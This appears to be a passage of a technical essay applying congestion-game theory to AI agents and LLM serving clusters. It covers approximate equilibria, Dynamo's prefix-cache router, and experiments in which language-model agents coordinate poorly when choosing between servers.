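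Equilibria that fall short of the worst in their class can still have high total delay and persist even when agents misjudge delays. In the earlier example of servers close to saturation, four detours per side produced 3.56 times the minimum total delay. An agent that detours spends 12.8 minutes on the link to avoid 16 extra minutes at home, so it would return only if it overestimated the link's delay by more than 25%. The fragility of the very worst equilibria is therefore little reassurance to an operator that can tolerate total delay 20% above the minimum but not three or four times the minimum.

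For infinitesimal traffic, Kleer and Schäfer (2016), in *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, limit the damage that misjudgment can do. They compare the true total delay at an equilibrium based on mistaken delays with the total at an equilibrium based on correct ones. Suppose agents underestimate delays by at most a fraction u and overestimate them by at most a fraction v. If all traffic starts at the same point, the ratio is at most

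1 + [(u + v)/(1 − u)] × m × r,

where m is half of one less than the number of nodes, rounded up, and r is the total traffic measured in units of the smallest demand. With one destination and errors of up to 1% in either direction, the true total can rise by about 4% on a network with 4 nodes and 20% on one with 20 nodes. The bound holds for any delays that never fall with load, and Kleer and Schäfer show that it is the best possible for a single start and destination. With several starting points, as in the network with a transfer link, the damage can grow exponentially with the number of nodes on some networks.

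### Choices that are good enough

An agent may not move for a very small gain, since moving a task takes time and estimates of delay are never exact. Language-model agents also leave larger gains unused, as in the experiment with fifty agents and two roads described later. Formally, an approximate equilibrium is an assignment in which every agent's delay is at most 1 + ε times the lowest delay it could get by changing only its own choice.

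Ignoring small savings can undo the benefit of a misjudgment. The agent that believed the link was 1% slower returned home because it mistakenly expected to save 0.02 minutes out of 12. If it had ignored savings below 1%, it would have stayed, and all ten tasks would have continued to cross.

A larger tolerance can also create new arrangements that no agent would leave. Suppose the link is twice as slow as before (a = 2), with b = 10 and five tasks per server. Exact equilibria then have at most two detours per side, and two detours per side put the shared cost 6.4% above the minimum. With four detours per side, a detoured task waits 13.2 minutes, when it would wait 12 at its home server. Agents that accept delays up to 10% longer than necessary would not switch, although the shared cost is 25.6% above the minimum.

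Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study routing in which each user contributes a negligible share of the traffic. All exact equilibria then have the same total delay. If delays are polynomials of degree d and the tolerance ε is small, the total delay at an approximate equilibrium can be higher or lower than this by a fraction of up to about √(dε). With a tolerance of 1%, that is about 10% for linear delays and 17% for cubic ones. The limit does not depend on the size of the network.

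Tolerance is less harmful on series-parallel networks, whose links are joined only one after another or side by side. With one start and one destination, the total can rise by at most a fraction ε and can fall by about hε, where h is the largest number of links on any route.

Cheng and Jiang illustrate the possible gain with a chain of ten stages, each offering two parallel links. The first link takes as many minutes as the fraction of traffic that uses it, and the second always takes one minute. At the exact equilibrium, all traffic uses the first link in every stage, and each journey takes ten minutes. If the traffic is instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the second link in a different stage, the first link in every stage carries nine tenths of the traffic and takes 0.9 minutes. Each journey then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 minutes. The fastest route would take 9 minutes,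 so each traveller accepts a route about 1% slower than the best and arrives 9% sooner than at the exact equilibrium.

Each group loses a tenth of a minute in one stage and saves a tenth of a minute in each of the other nine, so a small tolerance can have a much larger effect. But someone has to assign the groups to different stages, because tolerant agents left to themselves have no particular reason to settle on the better arrangement. A scheduler could use this tolerance to reduce the total delay without forcing any agent to accept a much slower route.

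### Agents with different errors

If all agents misjudge a link's delay in the same way, they still play a congestion game, but with the wrong delays, and improving moves still end at an equilibrium of that game. If each agent makes its own errors, the game may not have a potential function, and the earlier proof that agents settle no longer applies.

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, study games that are close to a game with a potential. They measure the distance between the two games, δ, as the largest difference in what any player gains from any single switch. They prove that players who keep making improving moves end up in a set of assignments where no one can gain more by switching than δ times the number of possible assignments.

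This guarantee can be too weak to be useful for a fleet. Suppose the ten agents each misjudge the transfer link by up to 1%, in different ways. This changes the time an agent gains by switching by at most 0.02 minutes. But because there are 1,024 assignments, the guarantee still allows assignments in which an agent could save about 20 minutes by switching. No single switch in this network can save more than 19 minutes, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any assignment.

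Some guarantee of this kind is still valuable, because games in general don't have one. Candogan and colleagues give an example with two players and two options each, where changing one payoff from slightly above zero to slightly below it turns a path that ends at an equilibrium into an endless cycle. At one point in the cycle, a player can gain two units by moving, so the players don't even stay near an equilibrium.

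Occasional mistakes can help agents choose among equilibria. Candogan and colleagues also analyze players who usually choose their best option but sometimes make mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. In a game with an exact potential, as mistakes become rarer, these players come to spend nearly all their time at the assignments with the best potential. In the network with a transfer link, those assignments have no detours.

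Mistakes tend to reduce the number of detours, because an agent always loses less time by mistakenly returning home than by mistakenly crossing, and its return gives an agent from the other side a reason to go home too. With four detours per side, a mistaken return loses the agent 0.4 minutes and a mistaken crossing loses it 3.8. With one detour per side, the losses are 1.6 and 2.6 minutes. Each further mistaken return loses more time than the last, so the decline in detours slows, and a fleet may finish its work before it reaches the best equilibrium.

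### What language-model agents pursue

Developers usually don't set a number for the weight an AI agent gives to others. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to infer this weight from agents' behavior. They ran agents based on Google's Gemini Pro model in separate sessions, so no agent could read another's reasoning or instructions. A coordinating program collected the agents' choices each round and reported the results.

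In the first of two games, agents bid for shares of one divisible resource. Each agent's share is proportional to its bid, and it pays what it bids. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, then in the equilibrium of a single round both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, repeated play led to the equilibrium. When told to maximize their total profit over several rounds, the agents changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Without any information about the number of rounds, their choices became unstable.

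A third set of instructions led to cooperation. Two agents were told that lower bids would benefit everyone, given low bids as the goal, and advised to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Over successive runs of ten rounds, they lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome. After bidding 0.1 against the other's 0.2 in one round, an agent noted that its profit had still risen from 0.50 to 0.566, and kept its bid low to encourage the other to follow. The result shows that agents can carry out such a plan without talking to each other, but it is weak evidence that they would think of it unprompted.

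The second game was a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity and a larger total makes every unit less profitable. With two identical agents, the equilibrium quantity was 5 each, for a profit of 25. The best joint outcome was 3.75 each, for a profit of about 28.1. Both agents began at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed two rounds later, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth.

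Yao and colleagues describe this behavior with two weights. One is on other agents' payoffs and plays the same role as α above, and the other penalizes differences between the agents' choices. The fitted weight on the other agent's payoff rose from 0 to 1 in five rounds. It fell to 0 when the researchers made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, and returned to 1 after they made the opponent lower its quantity to 2.5. In another run, this weight had fallen to 0.6 by the second-to-last round and was 0 in the last. The weights are best read as descriptions of single moves, because each round supplies only one choice per agent, which isn't enough to determine two weights without further assumptions. An agent that cooperates only while it expects future rewards may also just be selfish and patient.

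Patience could still help agents in the network with a transfer link, where a common goal alone does not. With four detours per side, an agent that returned home would wait 12 minutes instead of 11.6. An agent from the other side would then have a selfish reason to return home too, and its return would cut the first agent's wait to 10 minutes. The first agent would need to foresee this response and accept a small loss for one round, much as the agents in the bidding game did.

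The information agents can observe may affect the outcome more than their objectives do. Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two agents cooperated when each agent could see the others' individual choices. When agents saw only the sum of those choices, they acted erratically and did not approach the best joint outcome, although the sum was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs. An agent that sees only how many tasks each server carries similarly lacks information about the other agents' individual choices.

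## Request routing in a language-model serving cluster

In the models so far, a task can only slow down other tasks on its server, but on a server that runs a language model, it can also speed up later ones. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse work from the first when it handles the second. This gives agents a reason to send requests to the same server as well as to spread them out, and several equilibria with different delays can exist on identical parallel servers, even without ties or a transfer link.

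### How a cluster handles a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A server handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the stored results at each step. Computing speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode, so some clusters run the two phases on separate servers.

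The stored results for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so a server that still holds the results for the opening of a prompt can skip that part of prefill. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found in production logs that most requests reused stored results for nearly all of their prompt or almost none of it, because a request either continues an earlier conversation or starts a new one. A server discards some stored results when it runs short of memory.

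A router decides where each request goes. Georgiou (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference*, studied the router in Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for such clusters. It measures work in blocks of tokens and gives each server j a cost:

cost of j = ω × (prompt blocks that j would have to process) + (blocks of active requests on j).

The weight ω is 1 by default, and the router normally picks the server with the lowest cost. NVIDIA's *Router Design*, which describes a newer version of the formula, gives an example with three servers and a prompt of ten blocks. The servers already hold 2, 5 and 8 of these blocks and have 10, 5 and 9 blocks of active work. Each server's cost is the number of prompt blocks it lacks plus its active blocks, which gives 8 + 10 = 18, 5 + 5 = 10 and 2 + 9 = 11. The router picks the second server, although the third holds more of the prompt.

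Georgiou treats each request as an agent. Requests have no aims, but the router places each one where its cost is lowest given the current loads, as a selfish agent would. A central router can therefore produce the same outcomes as selfish agents. If the requests are equal, remain active and share no prompts, placing them one by one on parallel servers leads to an equilibrium. In a running cluster, however, requests finish at different times and the router doesn't move the others, so the loads can drift from equilibrium until new requests correct them.

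### Two prompts on two servers

Suppose two requests with prompt X and two with prompt Y arrive in every round. A request takes as many minutes as there are requests on its server, plus m minutes if the server doesn't hold its prompt. Each server holds only the prompts it processed in the previous round. The table shows the arrangements that can persist from round to round.

| Server 1 | Server 2 | Delay of each request | Delay if one request moved alone | Stable if |
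|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | Y, Y | 2 | 3 + m | always |
| Y, Y | X, X | 2 | 3 + m | always |
| X, Y | X, Y | 2 | 3 | always |
| X, X, Y, Y | – | 4 | 1 + m | m ≥ 3 |

The last arrangement has a mirror image with all four requests on server 2. An arrangement with three requests on one server is never stable, because one of the three has the same prompt as the request on the other server and can move there to wait 2 minutes instead of 3.

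If m is at least 3, both groups can stay on one server while the other is idle. The total delay is then 16 minutes per round instead of 8. If m is greater than 3, switching servers alone would increase any request's delay. Bilò and colleagues' result that different load patterns require exact ties doesn't apply, because it assumes that a server is equally attractive to every agent.

If the servers differ in speed, the two pairings can differ in total time. Suppose server 2 takes twice as long per request, and X has three requests per round and Y has one. The total is 11 minutes if X uses server 1 and Y uses server 2, but 19 minutes if they swap. The slower pairing is stable if m is at least 4. Keeping all four requests on server 1, for a total of 16 minutes, is also stable if m is at least 2. If prompts did not have to be processed again after a move, only arrangements that total 11 minutes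 would be stable.

A restart could lead to the arrangement with an idle server. While server 2 is down, all requests go to server 1. When server 2 returns with empty memory, no request would finish sooner by moving there. With m = 5, the first request to move would take 6 minutes instead of 4. But in the next round server 2 would hold that request's prompt, and a request with the same prompt would take 1 minute there. The other request with that prompt would then finish sooner by moving too, which would restore a good pairing. The router doesn't make the first move because it counts the full time to process the prompt against one request and ignores the time saved in later rounds.

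Some randomness can help. Dynamo's temperature setting makes the router choose a server at random, with lower-cost servers more likely. This eventually sends a request to the idle server, and others can follow.

Dynamo's formula also limits the imbalance. The router ranks a server that holds the whole prompt above one with empty memory only while the first server's active work exceeds the second's by less than ω times the prompt's length. Long prompts therefore allow much larger imbalances than short ones.

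Sending requests with the same prompt to the same server is often the right choice. *CacheRoute* (Cheng, 2026) tested a router that periodically assigns frequently used prompts to fixed servers. On 60 processors running a model with 70 billion parameters, requests could reuse stored results at a rate of 93%, compared with 64% under a router that ignored those results. The cluster handled 2.3 times as many requests per second as the best of five alternatives, within the same limit on delay. On two other workloads, reuse saved little work, and uneven loads across servers reduced or cancelled the gain.

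### When cost depends on who came first

Rosenthal's potential still works if the stored results don't change. We only need to add, for each request, the time to process the part of its prompt for which its server has no stored results. Georgiou states that there is generally no potential when requests differ in how much they can reuse, citing Milchtaich's work on agents with different cost functions. But Georgiou's own cost function subtracts the saving from a delay that is the same for every request on the server, and a game with costs of that form always has a potential.

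Request routing also settles if servers store new results but never discard any. Each newly stored prompt can only reduce the work needed for later requests, and the number of combinations of prompts and servers is finite.

The potential can fail when one request spends time processing a prompt and a later one benefits. Suppose that in each round two agents read the same new document, and agent 1's request always arrives first. As before, a request takes as many minutes as there are requests on its server, plus m = 2 minutes if it has to process the document.

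If the agents use the same server, agent 1 takes 2 + 2 = 4 minutes, while agent 2 reuses the stored results and takes 2. If they use different servers, each takes 1 + 2 = 3 minutes. Agent 1 therefore moves away, agent 2 follows, and the cycle repeats, with each move saving the agent that makes it a minute. There is no equilibrium for any m greater than 1. If the agents split the processing time equally when they used the same server, each agent's time would again depend only on the number of users, and the game would have a potential.

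Order also matters in *Scheduling Games with Machine-Dependent Priority Lists* (2019), where each server has its own priority list and a job waits only for the jobs ahead of it. With four jobs there may be no equilibrium, but one always exists if there are three jobs, if there are two servers, or if all jobs are the same length. With shared prompts, two equal requests on two servers are enough to prevent an equilibrium, because agent 2 benefits from agent 1's work but also slows agent 1 down.

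Requests can also keep moving between servers because servers discard stored results. *DualMap* (2026) warns that a router which alternates between following stored results and balancing load may repeatedly send requests to servers that have no stored results for their prompts. Its router uses the opening of a prompt to select two candidate servers. It prefers the one with more of the prompt in memory and balances load only when the wait for the first token would otherwise exceed a limit.

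### Delays measured near saturation

Georgiou ran Dynamo on three machines with eight NVIDIA B200 processors each. The tests used Nemotron-4-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion. Every layout had one prefill server, with two decode servers for the larger model and two or five for the smaller. Each request used one of five 128-token prompt templates and asked for at most 256 tokens in reply. A test program kept a fixed number of requests in progress.

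The table gives results for the larger model. 99% of requests received their first token within the time shown in the third column. The average total time is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the number of requests in progress by the number completed per second.

| Requests in progress | Completed per second | Wait for first token, 99th percentile | Average total time | Georgiou's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
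| 8 | 1.3 | 0.17 s | 6 s | 19.0 |
| 64 | 10.2 | 0.74 s | 6 s | 18.7 |
| 96 | 15.3 | 0.54 s | 6 s | 18.7 |
| 128 | 16.5 | 16.2 s | 8 s | 27.9 |
| 256 | 17.6 | 83.2 s | 15 s | 176.9 |
| 384 | 18.0 | 109 s | 21 s | 283.6 |
| 512 | 18.0 | 113 s | 28 s | 248.2 |

The index is Georgiou's estimate of how inefficient the routing is. Georgiou distinguishes three ranges of load. With one to four requests in progress, the index is high and unreliable. From 8 to 96 requests, it is nearly constant. At 128 or more, the prefill server is saturated, and both the index and the wait for the first token rise sharply. The smaller model, run with two decode servers, shows the same change at 128 requests, where its 99th-percentile wait jumps from 0.35 to 10 seconds. Georgiou did not test loads between 96 and 128 requests, so the two models may not saturate at exactly the same load. Georgiou suggests that they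 saturate at similar loads because both have one prefill server and the same short prompts.

Decode never became the bottleneck. The time between tokens stayed at about 22 milliseconds for the larger model at every load. All requests had to pass through the same prefill server, so none could avoid the queue by choosing a different decode server. The sharp rise in waiting is therefore not evidence of a bad equilibrium.

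A single request also had little effect, whereas one more task in the calculated example made the delay five times as long. Once the prefill server is saturated, one more request adds roughly 0.06 seconds to an average delay of 8 seconds or more, an increase of less than 1%. Requests with much longer prompts, such as those from an agent with a long history, would have a larger effect, but the tests didn't include any.

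### Why the index is not a price of anarchy

The index divides the total time a set of requests took by an estimate of the lowest total possible under a different assignment. The estimate uses a formula in which a server's delay rises with its number of requests, steeply near 64 requests, and falls if the server holds part of the prompt. Georgiou did not fit this formula to the measured delays. A matching algorithm uses the formula to find the assignment with the lowest total delay, but it does not account for how moving requests would change the servers' loads.

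A price of anarchy would use the same costs for both totals. Georgiou also didn't establish that the observed assignments were equilibria, and the observed times include the queue for prefill, which choosing a different decode server couldn't shorten. The index for the larger model was 84 even when only one request was in progress and had no competition. Georgiou says the index should be used only to compare settings and detect saturation.

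Georgiou also compared several ways of assigning requests under the formula alone. With eight or more requests, even random assignment or simple rotation came within about 10% of the estimated optimum. The choice of server therefore explains little of an index of 19.

Changing the router's settings made no measurable difference below saturation. With 64 requests in progress, 16 combinations of ω and temperature gave the larger model almost the same index. At 128 requests, the highest value was 1.6 to 2 times the lowest, depending on the layout. But three tests of the larger model with the same settings gave values between 27.9 and 36, so some of this variation is probably noise.

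Georgiou then tested a controller that raises the temperature when the wait for the first token grows. The number of requests in progress rose from 32 to 128 for three minutes and then fell. The table compares fixed settings with the controller during those three minutes, averaged over three runs.

| Layout | Index | Wait for first token, 99th percentile | Completed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
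| Smaller model, five decode servers | 66.4 → 21.5 | 8.2 → 4.2 s | 50.9 → 44.3 |
| Smaller model, two decode servers | 23.1 → 10.7 | 25.9 → 3.4 s | – |
| Larger model, two decode servers | 33.2 → 25.8 | 28.3 → 5.9 s | 18.2 → 11.6 |

In the first layout, the index improved with the controller, falling by two thirds, but throughput fell by 13%. If 128 requests were in progress throughout, the average total time per request rose from about 2.5 to 2.9 seconds. If not, fewer requests were in progress with the controller, and the servers had less work.

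The results for the larger model suggest a lighter load. After the controller switched settings, 99% of requests received their first token within about a second, and the rest of the answer took less than six seconds. With 128 requests in progress, the cluster should then have completed about 19 per second. The average over the three minutes was 11.6 per second, which is too low even if no request finished before the switch. The controller shortened the longest waits, but the tests don't show that it found a better assignment.

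Georgiou did not look for multiple equilibria, and the tests were unlikely to produce them. Every server could easily hold all five short prompts, so the choice was rarely between a busy server that held a request's prompt and an idle one that didn't. That choice is much more likely to arise when agents resend long histories.

### Models with divisible demand

Three economic models of shared computing obtain some form of uniqueness, each from different assumptions. None of them includes stored results.

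*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) models a Stackelberg game, in which some players commit first and others respond. Providers set prices, and users then divide their demand for tokens among the providers however they choose. Each provider's congestion rises in proportion to its load.

Guo and colleagues' theorem that the users have exactly one equilibrium is correct, but their main proof is insufficient. It relies on each user's cost being strictly convex in that user's own choices, and the triangle of Harks and Timmermans satisfies the same condition but has two equilibria. The theorem instead follows from a potential for the users' game, given in the appendix, which contains the square of every amount that a user sends to a provider. These squares make the potential strictly convex in all users' choices together, so it has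 only one minimum when demand is divisible.

Guo and colleagues estimate users' preferences from weekly traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that gives applications access to many models. They assume that the traffic is at equilibrium, and they need that equilibrium to be unique. If there were several equilibria, the same preferences could produce different traffic, and the estimates would depend on which equilibrium the users had reached.

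*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* assumes so many users that no single one affects congestion. Users choose how to adapt a model and how much data to use, but they all draw on one pool of computing power. Waiting time rises with total demand and has no upper limit. A lemma in the appendix shows that users demand less computing power when they expect more congestion, so only one level of expected congestion can match the congestion that results. This argument could fail if servers store results for reuse, because users might then want to send more requests to a server if they expected others to use the same prompt there.

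Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study users who divide streams of jobs among servers of different speeds. A server that can handle μ jobs per minute and receives λ has an average response time of 1/(μ − λ) minutes. They prove that each user has exactly one best response to the others' choices, and that identical users have exactly one equilibrium in which they all behave alike. Their proof leaves open whether identical users could also have equilibria in which they behave differently from one another, but the older theorem on operators with divisible traffic and parallel servers covers these delays and rules such equilibria out.

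A unique equilibrium can still be inefficient. Kishor and Niyogi prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit in their model, and that users send too much work to the fast servers. For example, suppose one server can handle 101 jobs per minute, ten others can handle one each, and very many small users together send 100 jobs per minute. At equilibrium they all use the fast server, because its response time is 1 minute, the same as on an idle slow server. Moving about 4.5 jobs per minute to the slow servers would reduce the average response time to 0.26 minutes.

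Divisible demand no longer guarantees a unique equilibrium if users must process a prompt on every server they use. Suppose two users each have two units of work and share two identical servers, where each unit takes as many minutes as there are units on its server. Each user also spends m minutes processing its prompt on every server it uses. If m is 0, the only equilibrium is for both users to split their work evenly. If m is at least 0.5, there are also two equilibria in which each user has a server to itself, because splitting its work would save a user at most half a minute of delay. The even split remains an equilibrium as long as m is no more than 2.

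## Sixteen agents choosing between two servers

In a serving cluster, a router decides where each request goes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models made this decision instead. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on one of two simulated servers before a deadline. When nine jobs were left, 36 assignments were equilibria, and each of these would have completed as many jobs as the servers could handle. But with four of the five models tested, almost every agent chose the same server, which is not an equilibrium.

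The experiment had four rounds. In each round, every agent with an unfinished job sent it to server A, sent it to server B, or waited. If a server received more requests than it could process, it picked which ones to process at random and rejected the rest. Rejected agents could try again in later rounds. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could process six jobs in each of the last two. All agents received a status report that was two rounds old, so it still showed A as down in the last two rounds. The agents could not communicate, and each was instructed to complete its own job.

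Ezaki and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Sol and Opus used a medium amount of reasoning before answering, and the others used little or none. Each condition had 12 or 24 groups of agents.

### Discovering that server A works again

An agent that trusts the old report has no reason to try server A. The researchers therefore compared three sets of instructions, which were a basic set, the basic set plus a 73-word reminder of its rules, and the basic set plus a 69-word description of how A might recover. The description gave A's capacity after a recovery but not when the recovery would happen. In one version of the experiment, Luna's agents missed 61% of deadlines with the basic instructions, 52% with the reminder and 7% with the description.

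To study discovery separately, a program sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 choose. Without the description, Luna's and Haiku's agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With the description and a more detailed layout of the status report, 58% of Luna's agents and 99% of Haiku's chose A. Haiku's agents crowded A and completed an average of 6.1 out of a possible eight jobs in that round. Luna's completed 7.5 because many stayed with B.

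The agents also crowded onto one server when neither had failed. In a control with A working throughout, they could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 Luna agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected then switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 0.83 when the agents could not see the totals and mostly tried A again. The two operators with a transfer link between their servers can cycle in the same way if they update at the same time.

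### The last nine jobs

For the main test, the program controlled every round before the last. It sent all agents to B twice, then one agent to A and 11 to B. This completed seven jobs. The remaining nine agents had one decision each, with six places available on A and two on B. A public record showed that a request to A had just succeeded. From this and the description of how A could recover, an agent could conclude that A now had its full capacity.

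An agent's chance of rejection depends only on how many agents choose the same server. The final round is therefore a congestion game, with the chance of rejection in place of a delay. The table shows the chance that a request succeeds.

| Requests to A and B | Success on A | Success on B | Best switch by a single agent | Jobs completed | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 67% | – | A to B, 67% → 100% | 6 | no |
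| 8 and 1 | 75% | 100% | A to B, 75% → 100% | 7 | no |
| 7 and 2 | 86% | 100% | none | 8 | yes |
| 6 and 3 | 100% | 67% | B to A, 67% → 86% | 8 | no |
| 5 and 4 | 100% | 50% | B to A, 50% → 100% | 7 | no |

With seven agents on A and two on B, an agent moving from A to B would be one of three there, and its chance would fall from 86% to 67%. An agent moving from B to A would be one of eight, and its chance would fall from 100% to 75%. If fewer than five agents choose A, it has free places while B is overcrowded, so agents on B gain by moving. Waiting is never worthwhile in the last round. Seven and two is therefore the only load pattern at equilibrium, and no agent in it is indifferent between staying and switching.

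There are 9 × 8/2 = 36 ways to choose the two agents that use B, so 36 assignments are equilibria. In each, the agents complete eight jobs, the most the servers can process, and leave one unfinished, so the price of anarchy is 1. The equilibria differ only in who gets a guaranteed place on B and who enters the lottery on A. Unlike the network with a transfer link, this one has no bad equilibrium in which the agents could get stuck. Their problem is to settle on one of the 36 equally good equilibria, all of which are non-symmetric because they require identically placed agents to act differently.

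### Nine agents with the same prompt

All nine agents received the same prompt, including the same history of three rejections by B, so nothing in it could indicate which two should use B. If all nine choose A, any one of them would do better on B, where it would be alone and certain to succeed. But if all nine follow this reasoning, they go to B and complete only two jobs.

Language models choose partly at random, so agents with the same prompt can still act differently. What they share is the probability of each choice. If each agent independently chooses A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs is

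Σ C(9, m) pᵐ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵐ [min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)],

where m is the number of agents that choose A and the sum runs from 0 to 9. Ezaki and colleagues use this formula to calculate the following benchmarks. The last column follows from the same probabilities.

| How the agents choose | Expected jobs completed | Chance of completing eight |
|---|---|---|
| Seven on A and two on B | 8 | 100% |
| Best identical random rule, p = 0.74 | 7.40 | 54% |
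| Symmetric mixed equilibrium, p = 0.81 | 7.29 | 46% |
| All on A | 6.00 | 0% |

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, all agents use the same probability and none can gain by using another. Both servers must therefore offer the same chance of success, which happens at p = 0.81, where a request to either succeeds 81% of the time. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players* that there is exactly one such equilibrium when every additional user makes a resource worse for those using it. Here the chance of rejection stays at zero until a server is full, but their argument still works because nine requests would overload either server.

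The best rule sends fewer agents to A than the equilibrium does, because an agent on A may take a place that another agent would have used. A request to A adds a completed job only if fewer than six others choose A, and a request to B does so only if fewer than two others choose B. At p = 0.74, each of these has about a 34% chance, so shifting requests between the servers would not complete more jobs. But an individual agent would succeed 86% of the time on A and 71% of the time on B, so it would prefer A.

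If every agent wanted to maximize the total number of completed jobs, the best rule for all of them to share would be an equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) for any game in which identically placed players share one payoff. In their example, two identical taxis must serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. If each taxi tosses a coin, they serve both groups only half the time, yet neither taxi can improve the result alone. They would do better if one favored home and the other favored work, but a rule that is the same for both can't specify which taxi should favor which group.

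A common goal would therefore raise the expected total in the server experiment only from 7.29 to 7.40 jobs if the agents still used identical rules. Reaching eight would require the agents to differ in some way.

### What the five models did

In the main comparison, each model made 216 decisions, nine in each of 24 groups. The table shows each model's choices with the record of A's success, and the average number of jobs completed with and without that record.

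| Model | Chose A | Chose B | Refused | Jobs completed | Without the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 215 | 1 | 0 | 6.04 | 6.29 |
| Haiku | 216 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| Sol | 216 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 2.12 |
| Opus | 212 | 0 | 4 | 6.00 | 6.21 |
| Gemini | 69 | 147 | 0 | 4.88 | 5.88 |

Four models sent essentially every request to A, left B idle and lost two jobs per group. Sol and Opus did this even though they reasoned before answering. Opus refused to answer four times, and the simulator treated each refusal as waiting, but A still received enough requests to fill it.

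Gemini made the opposite error. It sent about six requests per group to B, which could accept two, and about three to A, which could accept six. Although 23 of the 24 groups used both servers, the split was so far from the right one that Gemini's groups completed fewer jobs than the unanimous groups. The answers contained no readable reasoning, and Ezaki and colleagues do not determine the cause.

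Showing the record greatly helped Sol's agents, almost all of which had stayed with B without it. It made little difference to total completions for Luna and Haiku in this comparison. Without the record, about half of their agents tried A, so both servers received requests. With it, all the agents knew that A was working, and they crowded it. In the first run of the same test, fewer agents tried A without the record, and showing it raised completions by 1.83 jobs for Luna and 1.67 for Haiku.

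The shared probabilities explain the average loss well. In each of 72 conditions, Ezaki and colleagues estimated choice probabilities from 11 groups and predicted how many jobs the twelfth would complete if its agents chose independently. They repeated this until every group had been predicted. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by a mean of 0.056 jobs.

Luna came close to the best identical rule in one earlier condition, which used a more compact status report. Its agents chose A in 80 of 108 decisions (74%) and completed 7.33 jobs. But in two further runs with the same prompt, the share choosing A was 55% and 71%, and with the detailed report it was almost always close to 100%. Luna therefore probably had not worked out the right probability.

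### Revealing the number of competitors

The prompts listed 16 registered agents but didn't include how many still had unfinished jobs. Telling agents that nine still had unfinished jobs might have made the crowding obvious. Ezaki and colleagues tested this with Luna and Haiku, using 12 groups for each combination of model, report layout and information.

Haiku's agents chose A every time, whether or not they knew the number. The number's effect on Luna's agents depended on the report's layout. With the compact report, the share choosing A rose from 71% to 92%, and completions fell from 7.67 to 6.75. With the detailed report, the share fell from 100% to 80%, and completions rose from 6.00 to 7.42. Across the two layouts, the average effect on the share choosing A was zero.

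Knowing how many agents are competing may not help, even if they all play the equilibrium exactly. Ashlagi and colleagues study agents that know only the largest possible number of competitors and guard against the worst case, which leads them to act as if that many were present. With linear costs, this ignorance never makes them worse off and usually makes them better off. Success chances in the server game are not linear, but the effect is similar. Agents that assumed all 16 were still competing would choose A with probability 0.76 and complete 7.39 jobs on average, compared with 7.29 if they knew the true number. Alon, Meir and Tennenholtz (2013), in *The Value of Ignorance about the Number of Players*, find that revealing the number typically improves the outcome, but that in some games hiding it lowers total cost by a factor close to the number of players.

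When all agents know the number of competitors, they have the same information. It can change how likely they are to choose A, but it can't assign two of them to B. The same is true of a shared warning about crowding, which the same researchers tested on agents choosing between two roads.

### Rules based on a private number

A rule can split the agents between the servers if each agent applies it to a different number. Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told those with a number below 0.22 to choose B. The threshold is close to two ninths, the share of agents that should use B. The other agents could choose freely under a partial rule but had to choose A under a complete rule.

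In the first test, with 12 groups per condition and no information about the number of competitors, the partial rule raised Haiku's completions from 6.00 to 7.33 but reduced Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25. Luna's agents followed the rule when it applied to them, but 47 of the 87 that were free to choose also went to B, leaving places on A empty.

A second test used 24 groups per condition and told all agents that nine remained.

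| Model | Jobs completed without a rule | Partial rule | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| Luna | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |
| Sol | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |

This time, the partial rule helped Luna. The agents also knew how many competitors they had, so the harm in the first test may have depended on their not knowing this. The harm may also have varied between runs. Either way, a rule that leaves most agents free to choose is risky, because its designer has to predict what they will do.

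Haiku and Sol always followed the complete rule, yet completed all eight jobs in only 13 of 24 groups. The agents' random numbers are independent, so one group may have no agents below 0.22 and another may have four. With new random numbers, the rule would complete 7.37 jobs on average, and no rule of this kind can average more than 7.40. The results of 7.46 and 7.67 could exceed that limit because each test used only 24 groups.

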